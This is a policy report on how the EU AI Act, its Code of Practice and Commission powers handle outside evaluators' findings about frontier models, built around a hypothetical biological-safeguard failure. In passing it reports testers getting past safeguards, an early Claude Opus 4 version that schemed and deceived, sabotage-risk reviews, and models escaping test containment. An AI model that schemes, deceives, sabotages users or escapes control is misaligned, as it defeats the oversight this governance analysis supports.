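| It has independent biologists review the 30 answers, and they find that almost all were harmless | Probably, if the evidence is sound and the safety margin covers the remaining doubt |
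| It releases the model unchanged and reports only its own tests | No, because it left relevant results out of its decision and its Model Report |
| It releases the model unchanged after raising its limit from 5% to 35% | Almost certainly not, unless it can justify why a 35% failure rate is acceptable |
| It learns of the weakness after release and does nothing | No, because it must reassess the risk and update the Model Report |

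Moving the limit is the hardest of these to police, because companies may legitimately revise their Frameworks as they learn more. The Code requires companies to log how and why each Framework changed, and the AI Office receives the new version within five business days of its approval. These requirements should help. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. They pointed out that outsiders cannot easily tell such weakening from sensible adaptation unless the company explains the change.

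A company that has not signed the Code has only its general duties under Article 55, but it would struggle to argue that it had met them if it dismissed a credible warning without investigating it.

### Who answers for this inside the company

Commitment 8 of the Code requires a signatory to define who is responsible for managing systemic risk. It divides the work into four responsibilities and describes an arrangement that the AI Office will presume to be sufficient if it suits the model's risks:

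| Responsibility | Who holds it | What they would do about the 30 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board or another independent body | Check that management deals with the finding properly |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products, such as the head of product | Get the safeguards fixed and manage the risk |
| Support and monitoring | An executive such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products | Run the risk assessment and challenge a weak fix |
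| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate | Tell the board whether the whole process works |

Separating ownership from monitoring matters most when a finding is unwelcome. A head of product who has promised a January launch has more reason to accept a quick retest than a chief risk officer with no product to launch. Smaller companies can use a simpler version, with a single board member responsible for oversight.

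Commitment 8 does not specify what happens if these two executives disagree, so the company has to decide who can stop a release and should write this down in advance. Stelling and colleagues found that the published frameworks often left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Only Anthropic documented a position resembling a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the 12 developers scored 0% for internal audit. The 12 frameworks date from 2025 or earlier, so some companies may have improved since.

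The duties under the AI Act and the Code fall on the company, and so would any fine. Commitment 8 makes executives answerable to their board, but it does not let the Commission hold the head of product personally responsible for an ignored warning.

### Tracking a finding until it is closed

Internal audit is the part of a company that checks whether its other parts manage risk properly, and it reports directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) describes how frontier developers could use internal audit to meet Commitment 8. Its sample audit finding concerns a company that deleted conversation logs before it could investigate an incident. The record includes the finding's risk rating and impact, a recommendation, management's response, the person responsible and a due date. The auditors report findings to management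 and the board, and they need evidence before confirming that a finding is closed.

Gomez and colleagues designed this record for internal auditors' own findings, but it would work equally well for those of outside evaluators. The laboratory's finding might look like this:

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Finding | Safeguards against biological misuse failed in 30 of 100 outside attempts |
| Risk rating | High |
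| Impact | A novice could get substantial help with a dangerous pathogen |
| Recommendations | Retrain the filter, limit detailed answers to vetted researchers, postpone the release until a retest |
| Management's response | Will retrain the filter and postpone the release. Rejects vetting, because it would also shut out many students and doctors |
| Owner and due date | Head of product, 15 February 2027 |
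| Evidence needed to close | An outside retest of at least 400 attempts, with the likely failure rate below 5% |

The last line is the most valuable because it stops the head of product from closing the finding before somebody has shown that the engineers' change to the filter worked. If the finding is still open after its due date, internal audit can tell the board, which can ask why the model is still on sale or scheduled for release.

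However, a company can keep good records and still fail to act. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax, which had documented risk registers and procedures for handling incidents but left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them. Internal auditors therefore need to examine the safeguards as well as the paperwork.

Internal audits can also be too slow. In many industries, auditors review high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues quote an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit could miss three releases in a row. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, too long for a finding that arrives two weeks before launch. The risk officer therefore has to handle the immediate decision, and internal audit can later check whether the company kept its promises.

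A company's own auditors may also lack credibility with outsiders. Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house chief audit executive who brings in external specialists for particular reviews. This would let the company restrict its most sensitive information to a few employees while outsiders check important parts of the work.

### How companies have responded so far

OpenAI has given the most detailed public response to outside recommendations. In August 2025 it released its open-weight gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify. Before the release, it tested how dangerous the models could become if someone deliberately retrained them to cause harm, and it asked outside experts to review its method. According to the model card, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they marked as highly urgent. OpenAI also listed the other three urgent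 recommendations and gave its reasons for not adopting them.

METR's *Featured Research* includes METR's summary of its part in the review, dated 23 October 2025. Accounts from both sides are useful because a company may overstate how many recommendations it accepted. However, these recommendations were about how to test the models, and a company can agree to improve a test much more easily than it can agree to delay a product.

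In 2025, Apollo Research advised Anthropic against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, either inside the company or to the public, because it had found in testing that the model often schemed and deceived. Anthropic disclosed the advice in its system card, the document it publishes about a model's testing, when it released the finished model that May. It attributed most of the problem to the early version being too willing to follow harmful instructions. It said it had since worked on this and that the final version performed acceptably in similar tests.

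This response included the warning, an explanation, a fix and a further test, which is most of what one would want. But Anthropic ran the further test itself, so readers had to trust the company's judgement that it had solved the problem Apollo had found.

Anthropic also asked METR to review its pilot report on sabotage, the danger that a model might secretly undermine the people using it. In the review, published in October 2025, METR broadly agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of its argument. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence directly.

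Such reviews have become more regular. METR published one of Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 on 12 March 2026, and another of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on 8 May. On 22 September it published a summary of its pre-deployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. With a published series, readers can check whether a criticism from one review recurs in the next, a rough test of whether the company dealt with it.

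OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 may eventually reveal more about how findings influence its decisions. The terms quoted by thezvi include a second assessment by Transluce, planned to last about eight weeks in early 2027, and OpenAI intends to give Transluce information on how evaluation results affect its decisions to release models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the deal, but this right does not require OpenAI to reply.

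All of these responses were voluntary, and companies chose what to publish. The responses show that replying to outsiders in detail is practical, but not how often companies received a warning and kept quiet about it.

### Should companies have to respond or explain?

The EU could impose a "respond or explain" duty, requiring a company to answer each important recommendation in writing. The company could accept the recommendation and say who will carry it out and by when, or reject it and give reasons. It would send its answer to the evaluator and the AI Office. EU law already requires very large online platforms to answer their auditors' recommendations within a month, and aviation has a similar practice for safety recommendations after accidents.

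The duty would take little work compared with the evaluation itself. A company that has already considered a recommendation can explain its decision in a paragraph, and the duty would make other companies consider it. It would also save time for the AI Office's small staff, who could begin with the rejected recommendations instead of searching a long Model Report for signs that the company had overlooked something.

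Current wording shows why a firmer rule might help. The August 2025 version of METR's sample Framework includes the line "Independent external assessment may inform decisions". A company that adopted this sentence would have promised nothing. (METR does not present the sample as its recommendation.)

Replies could turn into a formality. A company could answer every point with "we take this seriously and will continue to monitor it". Brundage and colleagues worry that frontier auditing in general could become a "checkbox exercise", and a compulsory form with a box for each recommendation could easily become one. Evaluators could make this worse by listing dozens of minor suggestions to protect themselves from blame.

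Two changes would reduce this problem. The duty could apply only to findings that might change whether a risk is acceptable, and evaluators would have to identify those findings. The AI Office could also treat an empty answer as a failure to respond. This would require expert staff, since only someone who understands biological safeguards can tell whether a technical excuse makes sense.

Another worry is that evaluators would in practice decide which models are released. A company that rejects a recommendation to postpone a release creates a record that journalists, regulators and claimants' lawyers would want to read, so it might follow the recommendation even when the evaluator is wrong. The evaluator would then have great power without having to bear the consequences of a needless delay or weigh the benefits that patients or researchers lose in the meantime.

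This worry is reasonable, but it is not enough reason to drop the proposal. The company could still reject advice, and giving good reasons would protect it as well as expose it. It should also be able to correct factual errors before the report is final, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. Publishing every reply in full would increase the pressure on both sides and might tempt evaluators to soften their advice to keep a good relationship with the company. It seems better to send the full replies to the AI Office and publish a summary.

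A one-month deadline for replying to findings would be too long if the model launches in two weeks. If findings arrive before release, the company should have to reply before releasing the model, however long that takes.

Making the duty compulsory would probably require revising the Code or changing the law, but a company could adopt it voluntarily now by writing it into its Framework. If the company then ignored a recommendation, it would be failing to follow its Framework and would have to record that under Measure 1.3. Evaluators could also ask for a right of reply in their contracts, although those with little bargaining power would be less likely to get it.

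### What an ignored finding could mean in court

People harmed by a model may be able to sue its developer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI systems. If somebody integrates a defective model into another product with the manufacturer's consent, the model's developer can be liable for it as a component.

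An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. They do not have to prove that the company was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Suppose the company releases its model unchanged on 18 January, and an attacker uses it to produce a pathogen that injures someone. The injured person could use the laboratory's report as evidence that the safeguards were weak before the release. The laboratory's discovery of the defect would also undermine one of the company's main defences, that nobody could have discovered it given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

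The injured person may not know that the report exists. But once they present enough facts to make their claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The same presumption applies if the product broke mandatory safety requirements intended to prevent that kind of harm. Whether Article 55 counts as such a requirement is unsettled. The Code is voluntary, so breaching it would not be enough on its own.

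The claim would still be difficult. The company could argue that the attacker would have found the same information elsewhere, so the defect made no difference. It could also argue that the harm came from information in the model's answers, and that information is not a product according to a recital in the directive. The injured person would reply that the defect lay in the software's safeguards. No court has yet settled this. The directive does not allow the company's liability to be reduced merely because a third party, here the attacker, also contributed to the damage.

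The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. Only individuals can claim under it. In the earlier hospital example, a patient injured during the cyberattack might have a claim, but the hospital would have to sue for its own losses under national law. If the company in that example released its model on 16 November 2026, the older 1985 directive would generally apply. Lawyers have long disputed whether that directive covers software.

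Under the directive, a thoughtful reply to the laboratory is no defence if the model was still defective. The company's response matters much more in an ordinary negligence claim under national law, where a court asks whether the company behaved reasonably. An unanswered warning would look very bad in such a claim, and a documented retest could help the company a great deal. The Commission proposed EU rules to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

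Liability could also discourage companies from looking for problems. A cautious lawyer might advise a company to keep outside tests narrow and put as little as possible in writing, since any finding could later help a claimant. The Code's rules on outside evaluation and record-keeping limit this, but only for signatories.

Public authorities can go to court too. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", and accused OpenAI of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety and accountability. These are allegations under American law. But outside warnings that a developer never answered would be useful evidence for such a claim, and a record of prompt, reasoned replies would help rebut it.

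## Evaluations by the Commission and its own experts

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can check a company's account of how safe its model is. The AI Office can test the model, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it, with deeper access than outside evaluators normally get. By late November 2026, the Commission's only known enforcement steps against frontier developers were written questions.

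### When the Commission can evaluate a model

Article 92 in the European Commission's text gives two grounds for an evaluation. First, the AI Office can check whether a company complies with the Act, but only if the information it has gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. Article 91 lets it demand documents and, as Mondaq explains, any additional information necessary to demonstrate compliance. Second, the AI Office can evaluate a frontier model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after a formal alert from the scientific panel. It can do this without an alert or an earlier request for documents.

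The AI Office's choice of ground could matter in the hospital example. Suppose the company releases the model unchanged on 16 November 2026, and the testing firm tells the AI Office. To evaluate whether the company broke Article 55, the AI Office would first have to request the company's test results and records. If the company sent only its own reassuring scores, the information would clearly be insufficient. But Article 92 does not define "insufficient", so the company could argue that it had answered in full if it sent 3,000 pages covering everything except the weakness. The AI Office could avoid this argument by investigating the risk instead, and testing whether the model helps people break into hospital networks.

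An evaluation then goes roughly as follows:

1. The AI Office consults the AI Board, which gives its opinion but has no veto.
2. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal testing, its safeguards and its other measures against systemic risk.
3. The Commission decides whether to appoint independent experts or leave the work to the AI Office's own staff.
4. The Commission requests access to the model. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing.

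The dialogue is optional. It could save weeks of work if the company explains how its filters operate or admits the weakness at once. But it also tells the company what the Commission suspects, so a company that wanted to look good could patch that one problem before the testers arrived.

### What access the Commission can demand

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 2026, sets out the details of this access. Under Article 2, the Commission's decision must specify the technical means, components and conditions of access. The Commission can demand access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the infrastructure that hosts it, as well as the programming interface and source code mentioned in Article 92 of the AI Act. Evaluators can also inspect and change the system's state while they interact with the model. Their access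 may equal or exceed that of the company's own employees.

The decision can also set minimum levels of speed and capacity. These matter because an evaluator who needs 3,000 attempts to find a rare failure would take 60 days if the company allowed only 50 a day. The company must make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

The Commission can also require the company to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. A company that could read their prompts might train the model to pass those tests, or work out which weakness they were looking for. But logs also help a company notice that someone is stealing its model, so the Commission can demand this only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, the draft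 would have let the Commission require companies to "disable and remove" such logging, but the final text mentions only disabling it.

On paper, this is far better access than Apollo Research or METR negotiated with OpenAI. However, Article 2 covers access to the model, and its list does not include staff interviews or internal messages. An expert could establish that the model still helps attackers, but the AI Office would have to rely mainly on documents it requested under Article 91 to find out who at the company knew about the weakness and why they released the model anyway.

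It is also uncertain whether the Commission can use these powers before a model's release. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. The official said the Act would apply if a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market, so a company might challenge even this position in court.

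If the official's statement reflects settled policy, the Commission would not demand access to the hospital model in the two weeks before its launch. Public bodies could test the model in that period only with the company's consent, which companies sometimes withhold. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) mentions that Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release.

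### How the Commission chooses its experts

Article 4 of Regulation 2026/1755 gives the Commission several ways to find experts. It can publish a call for expressions of interest, and can use it to build a standing list from which it later picks people without another selection procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or hire experts through the EU's ordinary procurement procedures. Appointing panel members is probably the fastest route in an emergency, since the Commission has already vetted them.

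The experts must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, not only the one under evaluation. When the European Commission assesses this, Article 3 requires it to consider:

- ownership, governance, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider
- contracts between the expert and any provider over at least the previous 12 months
- earlier appointments to carry out evaluations for the Commission

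Working for the Commission creates no tie to a developer, so the last item perhaps addresses a different concern, that an expert who depends on Commission appointments for income could be too ready to find what the Commission suspects.

The rule on contracts will affect many of the best-known evaluators. If Apollo's four-month agreement with OpenAI ends in mid-March 2027, it will count against Apollo until mid-March 2028, even if the Commission wants to evaluate a Google model, because the rule covers contracts with any provider in the previous 12 months.

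The Commission only has to take such contracts into account, so this one does not automatically disqualify Apollo. If the Commission treated every recent contract as disqualifying, it would lose many of the people who know how to test frontier models. A sensible approach might be to exclude anyone with a recent contract with the company under evaluation, and to question people who have worked for its competitors more closely without excluding them.

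Experts must keep business secrets confidential and maintain proper information security, and the Commission must check this before appointing them. The company can object in writing that an expert lacks the necessary qualifications or independence, but the Commission can dismiss the expert on this basis only if the company's evidence "manifestly and unequivocally" proves this. (The dismissal clause cites the wrong paragraph for these objections, but the error should not change its meaning.) Article 3 does not pause the evaluation while the Commission considers an objection, so a company cannot easily use one to delay the evaluation. The Commission can also end an appointment if a change in the expert's circumstances casts serious doubt on their independence, or if they fail to protect confidential information.

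The differences from an evaluator whom the company hires under the Code are considerable:

| | Evaluator hired by the provider | Commission-appointed expert |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them | The provider | The Commission |
| Who pays them | Usually the provider, sometimes donors | The Commission |
| Access | "Adequate" under the Code, which in practice means what the provider agrees to | Whatever the Commission's decision specifies, as long as it suits the evaluation's objectives |
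| Who receives the report | The provider, which attaches it to its Model Report if it is available | The Commission |
| What follows | The provider must take the results into account when it judges the risk | The Commission can use the results to require changes or restrict the model |

The public may learn less from a Commission evaluation than from a private one. The Commission's experts owe it professional secrecy, and Articles 2 to 4 do not provide for publication of their reports. If an expert confirmed the hospital weakness in December, hospitals might not hear about it unless the Commission decided to tell them.

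### The scientific panel

The AI Office can draw on the scientific panel's experts, and the panel can also act on its own initiative. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules. The panel currently has 60 members, the maximum allowed, who serve in a personal capacity for renewable terms. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU member states or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each of those countries gets at least one member if a suitable candidate applies, and none may have more than three.

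In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) criticised these quotas before the Commission chose the members. Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament writing in a personal capacity, said member states had pressed for them. He doubted that every small country had an expert ready for this work, and argued that the panel needed independent evaluators with direct experience of finding risks in frontier models.

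The result looks like a compromise. The European Commission's list includes at least one expert from each of the 27 member states, and 49 of the 60 experts come from the EU, Iceland or Norway, one more than the minimum. Many of the remaining places went to well-known AI safety specialists, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research; Miles Brundage, whose proposals for audit levels appeared earlier; and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI.

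During their term, panel members may not be employed by an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare their interests, including relevant interests of close family, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations. The ban on contracts applies to the expert's own contracts, so the head of a testing firm that has a developer as a client could argue that the contract belongs to the firm, although they would surely have to declare it.

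Panel members can also have ties to the AI Office. El Cronista's *UN* identifies Gleave as chief executive of FAR.AI, which leads a consortium that the AI Office pays to work on chemical and biological risks. This does not make him dependent on any developer, but he would be judging his own organisation's work if the panel had to judge whether the AI Office's tests for those risks were good enough. The secretariat is responsible for identifying such conflicts, and the Commission must consider them when it assigns tasks.

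### What a qualified alert can force

Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members, currently 31 of 60. It must give reasons and describe the relevant facts.

The AI Office must process a complete alert within two weeks and decide whether to use its powers to request information, evaluate the model or require changes. If it decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board, and three panel members then advise the Commission on the measures. Otherwise, it closes the alert.

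This gives an outside evaluator an indirect way to force a decision. If the testing firm in the hospital example convinces a panel member, and that member convinces 30 colleagues, the AI Office has to decide. The panel can also hold a hearing to gather evidence if at least three members want one and the chair agrees, and an evaluator could present its findings there.

The procedure is still slow for a model that is about to launch. If the firm contacted a panel member on 2 November and the panel voted a week later, the AI Office's two weeks would end on 23 November, a week after the release. If the Office asked the panel for more information, the two weeks would start only once the alert was complete.

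The rules also do little to encourage alerts. Under the European Commission's regulation, members are paid only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so they would normally prepare their own alerts unpaid. To see a company's confidential documents, the member leading a task needs the support of a third of the panel, and the AI Office must then agree that the request is necessary and proportionate. If the AI Office refuses, it must give reasons. The article on handling alerts does not require reasons for closing an alert, although an unexplained closure would be hard to defend if the danger later proved real.

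### What the Commission has done so far

On 9 October 2026, Executive Vice-President Virkkunen called a special meeting of the panel. The European Commission said the panel discussed model monitoring, incidents in which developers lost control of models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Punto Informatico reported that Virkkunen mentioned incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in her speech, and some involving independent evaluators.

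The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the requests covered every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security.

The AI Office sent the new questions on 6 November. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as they should, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. The AI Office was still analysing the replies to its August requests.

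Punto Informatico called these requests an investigation, but Virkkunen said that information requests always come first and that the Commission could also open investigations. Neither she nor the Commission's account of the panel's second regular meeting, on 23 November, mentioned an Article 92 evaluation or a call for experts. Requesting information first fits the Act, since the AI Office can evaluate compliance only after finding the written answers insufficient. Given what Virkkunen said about the companies' own knowledge, some answers may well be insufficient even if they are honest.

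The panel's advisory work is also at an early stage. Its rules require the secretariat to publish opinions and recommendations unless they would reveal confidential information, but the Commission's account of the November meeting mentions no opinions, recommendations or alerts. Members spent the afternoon of the meeting defining their first work on evaluations and on the main systemic risks.

### Contractors and in-house testing

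The Commission began paying for outside help well before it gained its enforcement powers. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* described a €9.08 million tender for help with monitoring compliance, including assessments under Article 92. Five of the tender's six lots each cover one type of risk: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation and sociotechnical risks.

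According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, the consortium will give the AI Office threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models. The other members include SecureBio, SaferAI, GovAI and Nemesys Insights (SecureBio, 2026). Technopolis Group, a consultancy that helped the AI Office prepare the Code, won work on sociotechnical risks. METR has the AI Office's contract on loss of control.

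The tender notice copied in AuftragSelect's *artificial intelligence act* calls for contractors to develop evaluation tools that are private to the Commission. Keeping the tests secret prevents developers from training their models on the questions. But outside researchers cannot check the tests for mistakes, so the Commission needs people who can tell a good test from a bad one.

These contracts do not by themselves make a firm a Commission-appointed expert under Article 92. The Commission could appoint a contractor through procurement, but it would have to check the firm's independence first. For example, if a member of the CBRN consortium had tested a model for its developer during the past year, the Commission would have to consider that contract before appointing the firm to evaluate the same model.

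The Commission is also expanding its own testing. In September it told journalists that it was working on secure test environments for the most advanced models and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Its in-house scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, already compares models from China, the United States and Europe. LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026) reported that the centre runs open-weight Chinese models on its own protected computers, without a special arrangement with their developers. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is also testing Chinese models and has access to leading American ones. The Commission wants the two bodies to create a joint testing platform.

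Open-weight models are the easiest for the Commission to check, because no company can refuse access. But the Joint Research Centre's work is scientific research, and the Commission has not presented it as a check on whether a company obeys the AI Act.

The Commission is limited more by staffing than by its legal powers. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* quotes Virkkunen as saying that more than 40 of the office's roughly 140 employees work in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* reports that the unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. The current head, Matthieu Delescluse, has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience as an EU official, but had not previously worked directly on AI safety. With contractors' help, a unit of this size could probably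 manage a few thorough evaluations a year, but not one for every major release.

### Hungary's proposal for teams inside developers

Hungary wants the EU to be involved much earlier. In October 2026, it proposed a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts in an informal discussion paper. Its technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, described the idea on 1 December as he arrived at a meeting of EU ministers (444, *Tanács Zoltán*, 2026). The team would join while a developer was still building and testing a model, assess the risks, and slow or stop development if it considered the model too dangerous.

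Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* adds that Hungary wants the evaluators vetted in advance and security-cleared, and a network of national contact points for cases in which a developer loses control of a model. Tanács said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made similar suggestions about outside experts, but that voluntary promises were not enough and governments had to take over.

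In the hospital example, a FAST evaluator would already be inside the company when the finding arrived, and could delay the launch without waiting for the panel or the Board. An expert under Article 92 normally comes in later and can only report to the Commission. But a wrong decision by FAST could halt a useful model for months, and Tanács did not explain how a company could appeal.

FAST would almost certainly need new legislation. Article 92 provides for evaluations on specific grounds, not a permanent presence, and the Commission says it does not apply the rules during testing. Most frontier developers are American, so the EU would also need either their consent or a rule requiring them to admit the team as a condition of access to its market. The AI Office has struggled to recruit even in Brussels, and FAST would need people with the same rare skills who could also get a security clearance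 and work abroad for months.

Other governments support parts of the idea. Finland and Estonia called for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, along with EU-level measures for serious AI incidents. At the December meeting, several ministers stressed international cooperation on AI safety, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*, and Virkkunen spoke mainly about stronger cybersecurity. None of the reactions the article quoted endorsed putting EU teams inside companies.

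Martino Lena thinks access is necessary but not enough, because developers still largely decide what counts as "safe" and when a test is conclusive. In some capability tests of GPT-6 Astra, for instance, OpenAI counted a refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This is a cautious choice, and OpenAI disclosed it, but another developer could count refusals as failures and report lower capabilities. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to maintain a public list of the points at which developers make such judgement calls, so that they have to disclose each one in a comparable form. Commission-appointed experts could also use the list to decide which of a company's choices to test first.

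## How the Commission checks a developer's response and compels a better one

The Commission can demand documents from a frontier developer, require changes to a model, take the model off the EU market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. It is not required to use these powers, and nobody has to approve a company's response to an outside finding. Before the Commission can order better safeguards, it must evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. In early December 2026 it was reportedly preparing its first formal cases, against OpenAI and Anthropic.

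Suppose the company with the weak biological safeguards releases its model unchanged on 18 January 2027. An outside laboratory got past those safeguards in 30 of 100 attempts, while the company's own limit was 5%. The laboratory now tells the AI Office. The Commission has these options, roughly in order of use:

| Step | When the Commission can take it | What the company must do | If the company refuses |
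|---|---|---|---|
| Read the Model Report | When a signatory submits one | Explain why the risks are acceptable | It breaks the Code, and the Commission can demand the same material under Article 91 |
| Request information (Article 91) | When it needs the information to assess compliance | Answer correctly and completely by the deadline | Fine |
| Request measures (Article 93) | When "necessary and appropriate", and for risk mitigation only after its own evaluation | Comply with the law, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Fine |
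| Accept binding commitments (Article 93) | When the company offers them in a structured dialogue | Carry them out | The Commission can reopen the case |
| Order interim measures (Implementing Regulation 2026/1755) | When serious damage is an urgent risk and the company appears to have broken the Act | Obey, for example by keeping the model off the market | Unclear, because Article 101 lists no separate fine for this |
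| Impose a fine (Article 101) | When the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently | Pay, or challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice | The Commission has five years to enforce payment |

### From the Model Report to a formal request

If the company includes its own 2 failures in its Model Report but leaves out the laboratory's 30, the AI Office can ask about the obvious discrepancy. If the company includes both results and argues that the laboratory's test was flawed, the AI Office has to judge a technical argument.

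The AI Office will probably start informally. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers the office's "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not sufficient. A dialogue could get the filter retrained quickly, because the engineers can discuss the problem before anyone has accused the company of breaking the law. But the dialogue is private, so the laboratory may never learn whether the AI Office raised its finding.

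The Commission can next make a formal request under *Article 91* for the documentation that the company drew up under Articles 53 and 55, and for any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they send.

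In the example, the Commission should ask for every outside test of the biological safeguards, the underlying results, and the records of the decision to release. If the company then conceals the laboratory's report, the Commission can fine it for an incomplete answer. An incomplete answer would be much easier to prove than a failure to reduce the risk, since the Commission would only have to show that the report existed and the company left it out.

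### What Article 93 lets the Commission order

The European Commission's text of *Article 93* lists three kinds of measure that the Commission can request:

- (a) The company must take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54.
- (b) It must implement mitigation measures, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level.
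- (c) It must restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The word "request" makes these measures sound optional, but the Commission can fine a company that does not comply.

Point (a) covers Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, which contains the duties to evaluate a frontier model and reduce its risks. Article 53 deals with technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, and copyright. Article 54 requires non-EU providers to appoint a representative in the EU. The Commission could therefore use point (a) to make the company correct its technical documentation, which has to include its evaluation results, but not to make it retrain the filter.

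An overview by the Future of Life Institute describes the power as one to request that providers comply with "their obligations", without mentioning the missing article. Article 93 contains no explanation for the omission. The legislators may have wanted the Commission to establish for itself that there is a danger before telling a company how to change its model, or they may have left the article out by mistake.

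### Why an outside evaluator's report is not enough

The Commission can make the company reduce the risk only under point (b), which requires an evaluation under Article 92. Only the AI Office or experts the Commission appoints can carry out that evaluation. The laboratory tested the model for the company, so its report alone cannot trigger point (b).

A reasonable argument for this rule is that an order to change a major product can be very expensive, and the company may challenge it in court. The Commission will be better able to defend the order if it chose the testers, set the conditions and knows exactly what they did. A private evaluator might have made a mistake or have ties to a competitor.

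The rule causes delay because the AI Office has to consult the AI Board, get access to the model and repeat a test that a competent laboratory has already done. The public can use the model in the meantime. The Office can save some time by starting from the laboratory's methods, and the report also gives it a good reason to open an evaluation of systemic risk.

Point (c) contains no such condition. On a literal reading, the Commission could ask the company to withdraw the model because of the laboratory's report, but could not ask it to retrain the filter. That would be a strange result, and a court would probably ask why the harshest measure was "necessary and appropriate" when the Commission had not tested the model.

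A partial restriction would be easier to defend. For example, the Commission might ask the company to offer the model only to vetted biology researchers until it has fixed the filter. But this would have much the same effect as a mitigation measure, so the company could object that the Commission was using point (c) to avoid the evaluation that point (b) requires.

### Binding commitments

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a frontier model then offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk at EU level, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

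In the example, the company might commit to retrain the filter by 15 February, block detailed biology answers until then, and pay for an outside retest of at least 400 attempts. It could also agree to have the testers send their report directly to the AI Office. Article 93 does not expressly require the Commission to evaluate the model before accepting such an offer, so a private evaluator's finding can lead to legally binding safeguards without a Commission evaluation, as long as the company cooperates.

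The Commission can accept an offer from the developer that does too little. Article 93 gives the outside laboratory no right to comment on the offer, although the laboratory knows best how its testers got past the safeguards. The deal includes an outside retest only if the Commission and the developer agree on one.

The Act should also be clearer about what happens when a company breaks a commitment. The Commission can reopen its proceedings, but Article 101 does not list a broken commitment as a separate reason for a fine. To impose a fine, the Commission would have to show that the company had broken the Act in some other way, or request a measure that the company then ignored.

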